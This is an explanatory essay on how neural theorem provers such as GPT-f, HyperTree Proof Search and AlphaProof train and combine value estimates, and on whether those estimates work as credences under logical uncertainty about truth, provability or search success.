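# Learned value estimates in theorem provers as beliefs under logical uncertainty

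## Proof search, value estimates and uncertainty about mathematics

An automated theorem prover is a program that looks for proofs of mathematical statements. Many recent provers pair a search procedure with a neural network. In some of them, the network gives every unfinished proof a number, called the value estimate, that measures how promising the proof is. The search then focuses on the unfinished proofs with high values.

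Such a number looks like a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, but the belief would concern a mathematical fact. It is odd to assign a probability to such a fact, because mathematical facts do not depend on chance and standard probability theory leaves no room for doubt about what follows from one's own assumptions. Yet people do doubt facts that follow from what they know but that they have not worked out. Philosophers and computer scientists call this logical uncertainty.

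### A short proof in Lean

A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs in a formal language and checking them mechanically. Users of Lean, a widely used proof assistant, usually build proofs with tactics instead of writing them out directly. Tactics are commands that change what remains to be proved.

Lean's reference manual defines a proof state as an ordered sequence of goals, each consisting of a statement to prove and the hypotheses available for proving it. A tactic either fails or replaces a goal with zero or more subgoals. Proving all the subgoals proves the original goal, so a tactic that leaves no subgoals has proved the goal itself.

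Lean's *Interlude*, a chapter on induction in an introductory book about the language, works through the statement that k = 0 + k for every natural number k. This needs a proof because the book defines addition by two rules that distinguish cases only by the right-hand number: n + 0 = n, and n + (k + 1) = (n + k) + 1. The first rule gives k + 0 = k, but neither rule directly gives 0 + k = k for every k.

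The first tactic, `induction k`, produces two subgoals. The base case is 0 = 0 + 0, which the tactic `rfl` closes because both sides compute to 0. The induction step is n + 1 = 0 + (n + 1), and the prover may use the induction hypothesis n = 0 + n. The tactic `unfold` applies the definition of addition and turns the right-hand side into (0 + n) + 1. Rewriting with the hypothesis from right to left replaces 0 + n with n, so both sides are n + 1 and the proof is complete. Lean's kernel, the component that checks finished proofs, verifies the result independently of the tactics, so a faulty tactic can cause a confusing error message but not an incorrect theorem.

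### The same proof as a search tree

An automated prover is not given these steps in advance, so it has to try tactics. The chapter shows several it might try in the induction step. The simplifier `simp` fails without further instructions, but given the definition of addition, it reduces the goal to n = 0 + n, which is the induction hypothesis. Rewriting with that hypothesis from left to right, which is the wrong direction, makes the goal longer.

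```
k = 0 + k
└─ induction k                           [needs BOTH subgoals]
   ├─ 0 = 0 + 0
   │  └─ rfl                             no goals left
   └─ n + 1 = 0 + (n + 1)                [needs ONE tactic that works]
      ├─ simp                            fails
      ├─ simp, with definition of +
      │  └─ n = 0 + n
      │     └─ use the hypothesis        no goals left
      └─ unfold definition of +
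         └─ n + 1 = (0 + n) + 1          [needs ONE tactic that works]
            ├─ rewrite left to right
            │  └─ (0 + n) + 1 = (0 + (0 + n)) + 1
            └─ rewrite right to left     no goals left
```

A goal in the search tree may have several tactics below it, and only one of them has to succeed. Each tactic may produce several subgoals, and the prover must prove them all. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) compares this to a two-player game in which the prover picks the best tactic and an imaginary opponent replies with the subgoal that is hardest to prove.

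The prover can undo the wrong-way rewrite by rewriting in the other direction, but some mistakes can't be undone without abandoning the branch. Suppose the goal is "3 is even or 3 is odd" and a tactic commits the prover to the left half. The remaining goal, "3 is even", has no proof, so further work on that branch won't help. Lample and colleagues report that such dead ends are frequent and waste much of the search budget. The tree also grows exponentially with depth. A prover that tries ten tactics at every goal faces ten billion sequences of ten steps, so it needs some way to tell good branches from bad ones before exploring them.

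### Policy and value

Game-playing programs had met this difficulty earlier. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, presented AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a board position s and produces two outputs. The policy is a list of probabilities, one for each move. The value v is a single number that estimates the expected outcome z of the game from that position, with −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win:

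v ≈ E[z | s]

Training reduces the squared error (z − v)² between the value estimate v and the game's outcome z. To choose a move, AlphaZero simulates many continuations, favouring moves that have a high policy probability, lead to positions of high value, and have not yet been tried often. This makes the search very selective. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for the champion program Stockfish, and lost none of their 100 games.

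The value v predicts how games tend to end when a strong but fallible program plays both sides. It is not the probability of winning, since a value of 0 fits both a certain draw and a position that AlphaZero wins half the time and loses half the time. AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero, which dealt only in wins and losses, did estimate the probability of winning. Nor is v an estimate of the result under perfect play. Chess is a finite game, so every position has a definite result under perfect play, and that result is a mathematical fact like any other.

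In a theorem prover, proof states take the place of board positions, and tactics take the place of moves. The policy is the part of the model that proposes tactics. No complete list of possible tactics exists, so the policy generates them as text, a few at a time. The value estimate is the number the model gives a proof state. In the tree above, a good policy would seldom propose the bare `simp`, and a good value estimate would be much higher for n = 0 + n than for the tangled equation that the wrong-way rewrite produces. Meta AI's HyperTree Proof Search follows this pattern, as does Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues presented in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025).

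### Why probability theory has no room for doubt about theorems

Nobody has the computing power to find the 10^100th decimal digit of π, so a sensible person who has to guess gives each of the ten digits a probability of about 1/10. Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that the digit is nonetheless fixed, and whether it is a 7 is a mathematical fact, not a matter of chance. Yuan's other example is a large number N that nobody has tested for divisibility. A reasonable credence that N is prime is 1/ln N, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. Someone who then notices that N is odd should double that credence, even though they have made no new observation of the world.

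*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference between empirical and logical uncertainty with a computer whose program is known. An observer may be unsure of the output because the input depends on an unseen coin toss. This uncertainty is empirical, and only looking at the coin will remove it. The observer may also be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and they have not done the calculation. This uncertainty is logical, and thought alone can remove it.

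Ordinary probability theory handles the coin and not the digit. The reason is coherence, the agreement of a set of credences with the laws of probability and logic. Write P(φ) for the credence in a sentence φ. Yuan states coherence as three conditions:

- P is 1 for a trivially true sentence.
- P is the same for any two logically equivalent sentences.
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), for any φ and ψ.

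If a coherent reasoner is certain of the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the natural numbers, it must assign probability 1 to every theorem φ that follows from them, however long the shortest proof of φ may be. This is because, given the axioms, φ is equivalent to a triviality such as 0 = 0. Garrabrant and colleagues reach the same result using implication. If the 87,653rd digit of π is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7. A claim's consequences must be at least as probable as the claim itself, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

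A reasoner who already believes every consequence of her beliefs is logically omniscient. No actual mathematician comes close. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the primes, which mathematicians were unsure of despite a good deal of evidence for it. A logically omniscient reasoner would have no use for that evidence, because she would already know whether the hypothesis follows from the axioms. If it does, she would give it probability 1. It would be strange to call mathematicians irrational for weighing the evidence instead.

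In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012, originally from 1967), Ian Hacking considers someone who must bet money on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory of personal probability, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

One could require credences to respect an implication only after somebody has proved it. Hacking and others have proposed versions of this. Garrabrant and colleagues object that it leaves open what the credences should be before the proof, a question their own theory, logical induction, tries to answer. It is also unsafe to treat the false alternatives as ordinary possibilities. The Alignment Forum's entry on logical uncertainty imagines a bettor who gives probability 0.5 to each parity of a far-off digit of π. One of the two parities is impossible, and anything follows from an impossibility, including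 that the bettor will win a billion dollars. A bettor who followed that reasoning would pay an absurdly high price for the bet.

### Truth, provability and search success

A credence strictly between 0 and 1 can be a sensible attitude to a mathematical claim. But when a prover works on a statement, there are three different claims to consider, and a credence in one is not a credence in the others: that the statement is true, that it is provable (a proof exists from some given axioms), and that a particular prover will find a proof within a stated budget of time or computation (search success).

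A sentence can be true without being provable from a given set of axioms. Nearly all mathematicians believe that the axioms of Peano arithmetic never lead to a contradiction, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that, if this is true, those axioms cannot prove it. Stronger axioms, such as those of set theory, can. Provability is therefore relative to a choice of axioms, and even a logically omniscient reasoner who starts from Peano arithmetic may be less than certain that its axioms are consistent. A finite computation would settle the digit of π, however, so the true claim about it is provable, and the only obstacle is that the computation is too long to carry out in practice.

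A prover can fail to find a proof that exists. AlphaProof did not prove the third and fifth problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, both in combinatorics, although both have known solutions. It solved three other problems after two to three days of computation on each. A prover's success also depends heavily on how much computation it gets. Hubert and colleagues report results for the same collection of past Olympiad problems, with the same axioms, at three levels of computation. The success rate was 33.2% with two minutes on one of Google's AI chips per problem, 43.7% with twelve hours, and 58.3% with 500 chip-days, which included extra training on variants of each problem.

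Failure to find a proof is weak evidence that none exists. HyperTree Proof Search labels a goal "invalid" once every tactic its policy has sampled there either fails or leads only to other invalid goals, but a tactic the policy did not sample might still have worked.

Provided that the checker is sound and the axioms are true, search success implies provability, and provability implies truth. Coherent credences must then satisfy

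P(search success) ≤ P(provable) ≤ P(true),

and the gaps can be very large. In 2016 a number theorist might have put the truth of the Riemann hypothesis at 0.95, say, and the chance that some existing prover would prove it within an hour at practically zero. There is no conflict between these numbers.

Search success also differs from the other two claims in that it can depend on chance. A prover that samples its tactics at random may find a proof on one run and miss it on the next. If it succeeds on three runs in ten, then even a logically omniscient reasoner, who knows whether the statement is provable, should assign a probability of 0.3 to success on a fresh run. A value of 0.3 may thus reflect ignorance of mathematics, the randomness of the sampling, or both.

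The idea that a search tree yields the probability of a theorem is older than neural provers. The Chessprogramming wiki's page on the statistician I. J. Good quotes a passage about trees whose endpoints have provisional probabilities. The passage concludes that if one works back from the endpoints to the root, "the minimax value is the superficial probability of the theorem". It also treats the tree as showing whether the theorem is true, but strictly, a completed tree would show whether a proof exists. If the numbers at the endpoints come from a network trained on one prover's successes and failures, the number at the root may measure only how likely that prover is to find a proof.

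Many learned value estimates lie between 0 and 1, but that is little evidence that they work as probabilistic beliefs about mathematics, and it does not show which of the three claims such beliefs would be about. Designers choose the scale, and any score can be rescaled to fit that range. AlphaZero's values run from −1 to 1, and the formula (v + 1)/2 would map them to between 0 and 1. A certain draw would then have a value of 0.5, but this would not mean an even chance of winning. AlphaProof's values estimate the negative of the number of tactics still needed on the longest branch of the proof, so they are not probabilities as they stand, although they may well carry information about the chance of success. To treat a value of 0.3 as a credence, one has to know which event it is about, whether that event happens in roughly 30% of such cases, and whether the values of logically related statements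 fit together as probabilities should.

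## What the value estimates are trained to predict

The meaning of a value estimate depends on the labels in the training data and on the loss, the penalty that training is designed to reduce. Developers' descriptions of their estimates as measures of provability, difficulty and potential do not settle it. Together, the labels and the loss determine which output would minimize the loss. That output is what the network is trained to estimate, though a real network only approximates it.

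### Solved or unsolved

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) describes an early and simple target. The paper introduced GPT-f, a prover built at OpenAI that worked in Metamath, a formal language whose only rule of proof is substitution. At first GPT-f had no value estimate. Its search repeatedly picked the goal it had reached by the most probable tactics, sampled 32 new tactics there, and stopped after 128 such expansions.

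Polu and Sutskever ran this search on the theorems in their training set and labelled every goal it visited. They labelled a goal P if the search had proved it, even if the final proof did not use it, and N otherwise. They also added the goals from the human-written proofs in Metamath's library, all labelled P. They then retrained the language model to write P or N after a goal, and based the value estimate on the probability of P, which they called a "provability function". The next round of search used these values, and its outcomes provided new labels.

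The model learned to predict the letters by minimising log loss, also called cross-entropy. If the model gives P a probability q, the penalty is −ln q when the label turns out to be P and −ln(1 − q) when it turns out to be N. Now take all the goals that the model cannot tell apart, and suppose that a fraction p of them have the label P. The average penalty is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and its derivative is

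dL/dq = −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q),

which is zero only at q = p. On either side of that point the loss is higher. The ideal output is therefore the frequency of the label P among goals of that kind.

Suppose the search proves 30% of such goals, although 95% of them are true. An output of 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, while an output of 0.95, the right credence in the truth of such a goal, has an average loss of 2.11. Training will therefore push the network towards the frequency of search success and away from the credence in truth. This happens because a goal is labelled P only if a search found a proof, and N if the search stopped without finding one, even if the goal is true.

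Results from a later OpenAI prover show how much provability and search success can differ. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) moved the approach from Metamath to Lean. The prover's first version with a value estimate proved 56.3% of a held-out set of theorems from Lean's library with one search per theorem, and 66.3% with eight. The library includes only theorems that have proofs, so an ideal estimate of provability would be 1 for each of them. An ideal estimate of search success would average 0.563 for a budget of one search and 0.663 for eight.

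The frequency therefore depends on the prover, the computing time it is given, and the set of problems. A better policy or more computing time would raise it, and harder problems would lower it. Harder problems might lower it even among goals that look the same to the network, if more of those goals are difficult in ways the network cannot detect.

### How the labels depart from a plain success rate

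GPT-f's labels tend to overstate how often a single search succeeds, because Polu and Sutskever kept the P when the same goal turned up with both labels. If four searches visit a goal and each has an independent 30% chance of proving it, at least one will succeed with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. The label is therefore closer to a record of whether any search has proved the goal than a prediction of whether a given search will. Goals from human proofs add to the overstatement, because they count as successes whether or not GPT-f could have proved them.

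Other labels are too low. A search may leave a provable goal unproved because it spent its budget elsewhere, and Polu and colleagues acknowledge that their negative examples may include such goals. Once value estimates guide the search, these errors can reinforce themselves, because the search spends little of its budget on a goal with a low value, and the unproved goal then enters the next round of training as another failure.

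The derivation also assumes that the network has learned something general about goals. A large network can instead memorise its training labels and output values near 0 or 1, which lowers the loss on those examples without improving its predictions for new ones. Polu and Sutskever found that such overfitting badly damaged their repeated rounds of training, and suspected that it made the model too optimistic about the training theorems. They stopped each round when the validation loss reached its minimum.

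HyperTree Proof Search uses log loss too, but with softer labels. Lample and colleagues have the critic choose between two words, PROVABLE and UNPROVABLE, and take the probability of PROVABLE as the value. The target is 1 for a goal that the search has solved and 0 for one it has labelled invalid. Many goals are neither when a search ends. GPT-f would have counted them as failures, which Lample and colleagues consider too pessimistic. If the search has visited such a goal often enough, they use

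target = W/N,

where N is the number of times the search tried its preferred tactic at that goal and W is the sum of the value estimates it obtained by doing so.

When targets lie between 0 and 1, the critic minimises log loss by predicting the average target. The target, W/N, is made up partly of the critic's own earlier estimates. If the critic gave about 0.6 to the unfinished states below a goal, the goal's target may be about 0.6 even though no search has ever proved the goal. This is a sensible way to pass information back from states where the search got further, and it wastes less data than labelling every unfinished goal a failure. But a value of 0.6 need not mean that 60% of searches succeed.

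It is also unclear which prover the value would describe. During training, Lample and colleagues load new versions of the policy and critic every five minutes and randomly vary the search settings between attempts, so the critic's data come from a succession of slightly different provers. They describe the critic as estimating "our ability to find a proof for this goal", which is more accurate than the word PROVABLE.

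A different loss can lead to the same frequency on another scale. Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *HunyuanProver*, a Lean prover from the Chinese company Tencent, trained what they call a process reward model. A state in the search tree gets the label +1 if it leads to a complete proof and −1 if it does not, and training minimises the squared error. For states that succeed with frequency p, the average error is

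p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)(−1 − v)²,

which is smallest at v = 2p − 1. The ideal value for a state that the prover finishes 30% of the time is −0.4, and (v + 1)/2 turns this back into 0.3. Li and colleagues define the model's output in terms of the policy alone, as the possibility of proving the statement by following the policy from that state. But the labels come from searches that an earlier critic guided, so the frequency belongs to the policy and the critic together.

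### Steps instead of successes

A search has reason to prefer short proofs, which usually take less work to find. Polu and colleagues therefore replaced GPT-f's two labels with eleven. Bucket 0 is for goals that the search did not prove, which count as having proofs of infinite length. Bucket 1 is for proofs of more than 20 tactics, and buckets 2 to 10 divide up the shorter proofs, with the shortest in bucket 10. The model predicts a probability for each bucket, and the ideal prediction under log loss is again the frequency of each label. The value estimate is the average bucket number, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. (The printed formula divides by 11, the number of buckets, but the accompanying example, in which a certain bucket 10 has the value 1, requires division by 10.)

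The average combines the chance of success with the length of the proof. A goal that is certain to be in bucket 5, with a proof of roughly a dozen tactics, has a value of 0.5. So does a goal with an even chance of having a very short proof or no proof. The eleven probabilities give an estimate of the chance of success, which is 1 minus the probability of bucket 0, but this estimate can't be recovered from the average alone.

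Polu and colleagues discard every search that fails to prove its theorem, so theorems the prover never proves contribute no training data. Their negative examples are goals left unproved in searches that proved the theorem by another route. One minus the probability of bucket 0 therefore estimates how often the prover proves a goal of this kind when it also proves the theorem it started from. When several searches prove the same goal, they keep only the shortest proof length.

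The new target guided search slightly better than the old one. With the eleven buckets, the model proved 56.3% of the held-out library theorems in one search each, compared with 55.6% when the same model was trained with goals labelled only as proved or unproved. Polu and colleagues also wanted the system to move towards shorter proofs over successive rounds.

*QEDCartographer*, by Sanchez-Stern, Varghese and colleagues, presents a prover for the Coq proof assistant that converts proof length into a number between 0 and 1. It defines the value of a goal as γⁿ, where n is the number of steps needed to prove it and γ is 0.9. A goal five steps from completion has a value of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. This value represents the number of steps, not a 59% chance of success, and taking its logarithm to base 0.9 recovers the 5.

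Failure affects this target in one case. If every tactic that the system's tactic predictor proposes for a goal causes an error, the target is 0. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues note that a system built on that predictor can never prove such goals, although a proof may still exist, as with the goals that HyperTree Proof Search labels invalid. To save time and improve training, they kept only the 15,005 goals whose known proofs have three to five steps, so the network's estimates for longer proofs rest on few direct examples.

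HunyuanProver has a second critic that estimates the number of remaining steps, up to a maximum of 64. Exact numbers are hard to predict for complicated states, so the critic narrows the range in stages. On a scale from 1 to 8, it would represent 6 as the upper half, then the third quarter, then 6 itself. States with similar distances share the first part of this description, and the search compares the coarse parts first. Although the critic's estimate is not a probability, it guided the search well. HunyuanProver scored 68.4% with it on a standard set of 244 competition problems, compared with 64.8% when the policy's own probabilities guided the search.

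### AlphaProof's value head

AlphaProof's target is also a length. The system receives a reward of −1 for each tactic it applies, and the return from a proof state is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the proof. A state that takes seven more tactics therefore has a return of −7. When a tactic splits a goal into independent subgoals, the return is the lowest of the subgoals' returns, so subgoals that take four and nine tactics count as −9 rather than −13. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule to encourage the system to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

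In the proof of k = 0 + k, for example, the tactic `induction k` splits the goal into a base case and an induction step. The base case takes one tactic and has a return of −1. The induction step takes two, `unfold` and the rewrite, and has a return of −2. The original goal's return is the lower of these, −2, minus 1 for the induction tactic, which gives −3, although the whole proof contains four tactics.

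The value head, the part of the network that outputs the value estimate, predicts this return. In Hubert and colleagues' design, it spreads probability over 64 bins, and the value is the average of the resulting distribution. These are probabilities of different returns, not the probability that a proof exists. They would describe uncertainty about success only if some of the training examples were failures.

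None of them are. The value head starts with lengths from human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. In the main phase of training, AlphaProof attempts to prove or disprove millions of statements, and the system extracts the proofs and disproofs it finds. These supply 90% of each training batch, and Mathlib supplies the other 10%. Failed attempts, in the words of Hubert and colleagues, "are filtered out and do not contribute to network updates". The ideal output is therefore

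V(s) = −(average number of tactics on the longest branch, given that AlphaProof found a proof through s).

The formal definition of the task also lets an attempt end when its budget runs out. If these timeouts had stayed in the data with suitably low returns, the value would have partly reflected the chance of failure. Because they were removed, a state that AlphaProof finishes once in a thousand attempts contributes only the length of that one successful proof. If that proof is four tactics long, the target is −4, the same as for a state that AlphaProof always finishes in four.

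A goal with no proof, such as "3 is even", has no correct proof length for the network to learn. The network will still output a length, based on the provable goals that the unprovable one resembles. AlphaProof disproves a statement by proving its negation, so a disproof trains the network to predict how long the negation takes to prove and provides no target for the original statement.

AlphaProof's disproofs could also have been used to train a network to predict whether statements are true, which its value head is not trained to do. The label would be 1 for statements AlphaProof had proved and 0 for those it had disproved, with undecided statements left out. The network's ideal output would be the frequency of true statements among those of the same kind that AlphaProof can decide. This would be much closer to a credence in truth, though it could be badly wrong for statements too hard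 for AlphaProof to prove or disprove.

Before the search uses V, it converts it to a positive number:

Q = γ^(−V − 1), with γ = 0.99.

For a state with n tactics left, V is −n and Q is 0.99^(n − 1). Q is 1 with one tactic left, about 0.83 with twenty, and about 0.5 with seventy. Q always lies between 0 and 1, but it is computed from V alone, so if V contains no information about failure except what can be inferred from length, neither does Q.

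The designers chose the 0.99 in Q = 0.99^(n − 1) as a setting for the search, rather than measuring it as a success rate. Q would be the probability of getting through every tactic after the first if each had an independent 1% chance of going wrong. If the designers had chosen 0.95, the same prediction of twenty tactics would have given a Q of 0.38 instead of 0.83.

### A long routine proof and a short lucky one

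A prover might face two proof states. State A requires a long but routine calculation, which the prover completes 90% of the time in 20 tactics. State B can be proved in 3 tactics with a clever lemma, which the policy proposes 30% of the time. Otherwise, the search runs out of budget.

A critic that has learned the frequency of success will give A 0.9 and B 0.3. AlphaProof's formula leaves out the failures and gives A 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83, and B 0.99², or about 0.98. The order is reversed. The other targets also disagree, if one imagines an ideal network for each and lets failures count wherever the target provides for them:

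| Target | State A | State B | Higher-ranked state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for success, 0 for failure | 0.90 | 0.30 | A |
| +1 for success, −1 for failure | 0.80 | −0.40 | A |
| Eleven length buckets, failure in bucket 0 | about 0.18 | about 0.27 | B |
| 0.9ⁿ for success, 0 for failure | 0.11 | 0.22 | B |
| 0.99ⁿ for success, 0 for failure | 0.74 | 0.29 | A |
| Number of steps, given success | 20 | 3 | B |
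| AlphaProof's Q | 0.83 | 0.98 | B |

The fourth and fifth rows differ only in the discount, but the states rank differently in them. A discount of 0.9 penalises 17 extra tactics so heavily that B's short proof outweighs its high failure rate.

Ranking B first can still be reasonable. Suppose that proving either state would complete the theorem, that the prover can try again after a failure, and that each attempt, successful or not, uses as many tactics as the successful proof contains. B then takes 3/0.3 = 10 tactics per success on average, and A takes 20/0.9, or about 22, so a designer who wants proofs quickly may reasonably choose a target that favours B. But 0.98 is not B's chance of success, which is 0.3.

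In practice the conflict will often be milder than in this example. Long proofs offer more opportunities to go wrong, so states with many steps left probably tend to have lower success rates, and a length estimate can rank many states correctly by both proof length and success rate. But the strength of this correlation depends on the problems, and training on successes alone cannot correct the estimate where the correlation fails.

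### Preferences and prompted probabilities

Some newer systems write a whole proof, run Lean on it, and try to repair the errors, rather than building the proof tactic by tactic. Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, train a value function to choose between repairing one of the failed attempts and starting over. Its input is the problem, the failed proof and Lean's error messages. It is trained on comparisons that rank later attempts above earlier ones when a chain of repairs ended in a correct proof. Other comparisons rank a fresh start above a failed attempt whose repairs did not produce a correct proof.

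In the standard method for learning from such comparisons, the network gives each option a number V, and the modelled probability that option i ranks above option j is

1/(1 + e^−(Vᵢ − Vⱼ)).

The predictions and the loss depend only on the difference between the values. Adding 100 to every value would change neither, so no particular value can represent a 30% chance of success, or certainty.

The search then chooses which option to work on with probability proportional to e^V. Two options with values of 2 and 1 get about 73% and 27% of the search effort, and values of 102 and 101 would give the same split. These percentages add up to 100%, but they are shares of effort, not chances of success, so both options could be almost certain to succeed or both could be hopeless.

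One can also ask a general-purpose language model to state a probability. The question can be about truth, provability or search success, whereas a trained critic's target is fixed by its training. The wording determines what a good answer would be, but training may not have pushed the model towards giving one.

Ordinary language-model training uses log loss on text, so the earlier derivation applies to it too. The ideal output is how often each possible next word follows in similar texts. If writers who discuss some conjecture usually put its probability at 90%, a model with the lowest possible loss will usually write "90%" as well, whether or not 90% of such conjectures turn out to be true. Later training may make the stated probabilities more accurate, particularly if developers score them against results. The developers would then have to decide which results to count. If they counted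 the successes and failures of one prover, the model would have the same target as an ordinary critic.

GPT-f's first search and HunyuanProver's baseline both decided where to look next using a different quantity, the probability that a policy assigns to a tactic. This probability measures how likely the model is to write the tactic, and a model may be almost certain to write a tactic that fails.

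### Search success as a fact about a computation

A critic trained on solved-or-unsolved labels estimates whether the search will succeed, not whether the statement is true. The estimate is still relevant to logical uncertainty, because how the prover behaves is itself a mathematical question.

When a prover samples tactics at random, it normally uses a pseudorandom generator, which computes its whole sequence of choices from a starting number called the seed. The program, the network's weights, the statement, the seed and the search budget (say, 512 expansions) therefore determine whether the search finds a proof, just as the definition of π determines its 87,653rd digit. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.3 to finding a proof is uncertain about a fact that already follows from these inputs and that running the program would reveal.

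An estimate of search success can therefore count as logical uncertainty without estimating whether the theorem is true. It resembles the credence of 1/ln N that an untested number N is prime. In both cases, one assigns a mathematical object to a class, uses the frequency for that class as the estimate, and could become certain by doing the calculation. The critic differs in that it is part of the program whose result it estimates.

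Real provers fit this description imperfectly. HunyuanProver stops a tactic after 60 seconds, and AlphaProof also limits tactics by clock time. Whether a slow tactic finishes may then depend on how busy the computer is, an empirical fact that reasoning about the program can't establish. Limits on the number of expansions or computational steps avoid this problem.

Usually nobody has fixed the seed when the critic produces its estimate. Let r be the fraction of seeds on which the search would succeed from a given state. A critic cannot calculate r, and its ideal output is the average of r over all the states that it cannot tell apart. An output of 0.3 is compatible with very different situations:

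- Every such state succeeds on 30% of seeds. All the uncertainty is then about the random draw.
- Three states in ten succeed on every seed and the other seven on none. All the uncertainty is then logical.
- Half the states succeed on 50% of seeds and half on 10%. The uncertainty is then a mixture.

One can measure the mixture. Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0. If the average success rate is p, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), and it splits into two parts:

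p(1 − p) = average of r(1 − r) + variance of r.

The average of r(1 − r) comes from the random seed, and the variance of r comes from not knowing which kind of state one has. In the mixed case, the total variance is 0.21 = 0.17 + 0.04, so about a fifth of it is logical. Log loss does not reward the critic for distinguishing the three cases, since 0.3 is the ideal output in all of them. Telling them apart requires running the search many times from the same state with different seeds.

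## How proof search combines and revises the estimates

A critic estimates the value of one proof state at a time, but the chance of proving a theorem depends on many states further down the search tree. The search therefore needs rules for passing these estimates up the tree. If the estimates are to count as credences, the rules must respect the limits probability theory places on how the credence in a whole can depend on the credences in its parts.

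### From a leaf to the root

HyperTree Proof Search, the prover of Lample and colleagues, works in passes. On each pass it follows its preferred tactics down from the theorem, through every subgoal they create, until it reaches unexplored goals. It tries new tactics on each of these leaves and gives the leaf a value of 1 if it is now solved, 0 if it is invalid, and the critic's estimate otherwise. Then it works back up to the theorem, multiplying the values of each tactic's subgoals.

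Suppose a tactic splits a theorem G into subgoals A and B, and the critic gives them values of 0.6 and 0.5. On the next pass, the search goes one tactic deeper. It solves one of the new subgoals, C, and the critic gives the other two 0.80 and 0.75.

```
First pass                     Second pass

G   0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30           G   0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60
├─ A   0.6                     ├─ A   1 × 0.80 = 0.80
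└─ B   0.5                     │  ├─ C   solved: 1
                               │  └─ D   0.80
                               └─ B   0.75
                                  └─ E   0.75
```

The average W/N, which supplies the critic's training targets for unfinished goals, also guides the search. After these two passes, the tactic at G has N = 2 and W = 0.90, so its average value Q = W/N is 0.45. In Lean and Metamath, the search chooses the tactic with the highest score

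Q + c × P × √(total passes through the goal) / (1 + N),

where P is the tactic's probability under the policy and c is a constant. As in AlphaZero, the second term favours likely but seldom-tried options. It shrinks as N grows, so the choice among well-tested tactics depends mainly on Q.

### When every subgoal needs a proof

The product is the right probability if the subgoals are independent, meaning that success on one does not change the chance of success on the other. Lample and colleagues assume this "for simplicity". Without the assumption, the separate probabilities p and q determine only a range:

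max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q).

The upper limit holds because proving both subgoals cannot be more likely than proving the less likely one. The lower limit holds because the chance of proving at least one, p + q − P(both), cannot exceed 1. For A and B in the first pass, the range runs from 0.1 to 0.5. The range is wider with many subgoals. Ten subgoals at 0.9 each can have a joint probability anywhere from 0 to 0.9, while the product of their estimates is 0.35.

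Subgoals often depend on the same missing idea. Suppose two subgoals need the same lemma, the prover has an even chance of finding it, and everything else is routine. Each subgoal then has a probability of 0.5. The joint probability is also 0.5, because the prover will prove both or neither, but the product rule gives 0.25. The rule is therefore biased against tactics that split a goal into many similar cases, even when one argument would settle them all.

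Provers do check for one kind of dependence. To prove that some number is both even and prime, a Lean user can leave the number blank and work on the two properties separately. Filling the blank with 4 proves the first property but makes the second impossible to prove. HyperTree Proof Search therefore keeps subgoals together if they share such a blank, called a metavariable in Lean. So does the open-source Lean prover that Wang, Ren and colleagues present in *REAP* (2026). Proofs of the separated subgoals can't conflict, but the subgoals' chances of success are not necessarily independent, because both may need the same lemma.

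The size of the error depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Let r₁ and r₂ be the fractions of random seeds on which the prover would succeed on each subgoal. If the two searches use separate seeds and budgets, then

P(both) = average of r₁r₂ = pq + covariance of r₁ and r₂.

If every such subgoal succeeds on exactly half the seeds, the covariance is 0 and the product is correct. In the lemma example, r₁ and r₂ are either both 1 or both 0, so the covariance is 0.25 and the joint probability is 0.5, while the product gives 0.25. The product rule's error therefore comes from logical uncertainty that the subgoals share, not from the randomness of the sampling.

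AlphaProof uses a minimum instead of a product. Its values are negative proof lengths, and Hubert and colleagues pass the lowest of the subgoals' values up the tree, the same rule they use for the training returns. This rule needs no assumption about independence when the lengths are known, but it is optimistic when they are uncertain. If each of two branches takes 2 or 10 tactics with equal probability, each averages 6. If the lengths are also independent, at least one branch takes 10 tactics three times in four, and the longer branch averages 8. The minimum rule passes up −6, which would be right only if the two branches were always equally long.

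If the values were probabilities, the minimum would be the upper limit of the range above. It gives the right answer for the two subgoals that need the same lemma, but gives 0.5 instead of 0.25 for two unrelated ones. It also gives ten subgoals at 0.9 the same value as a single subgoal at 0.9.

HyperTree Proof Search follows all subgoals on every pass, while AlphaProof chooses one at a time. AlphaProof gives priority to the unproved subgoal that looks hardest by replacing Q with 1 − Q in the selection score. This saves effort when that subgoal turns out to be impossible, because proving the easier ones would then be useless.

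### When one tactic is enough

Alternative tactics need a different rule, because a goal is solved as soon as one of them works. Consider three tactics with chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which the search has tried on 70, 20 and 10 passes. Each pass sends up the value of the tactic it chose, so the average that reaches the level above is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.49.

The chance that at least one of the three tactics works is no lower than 0.6, the chance that the best one works. If their successes are independent, it is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.75.

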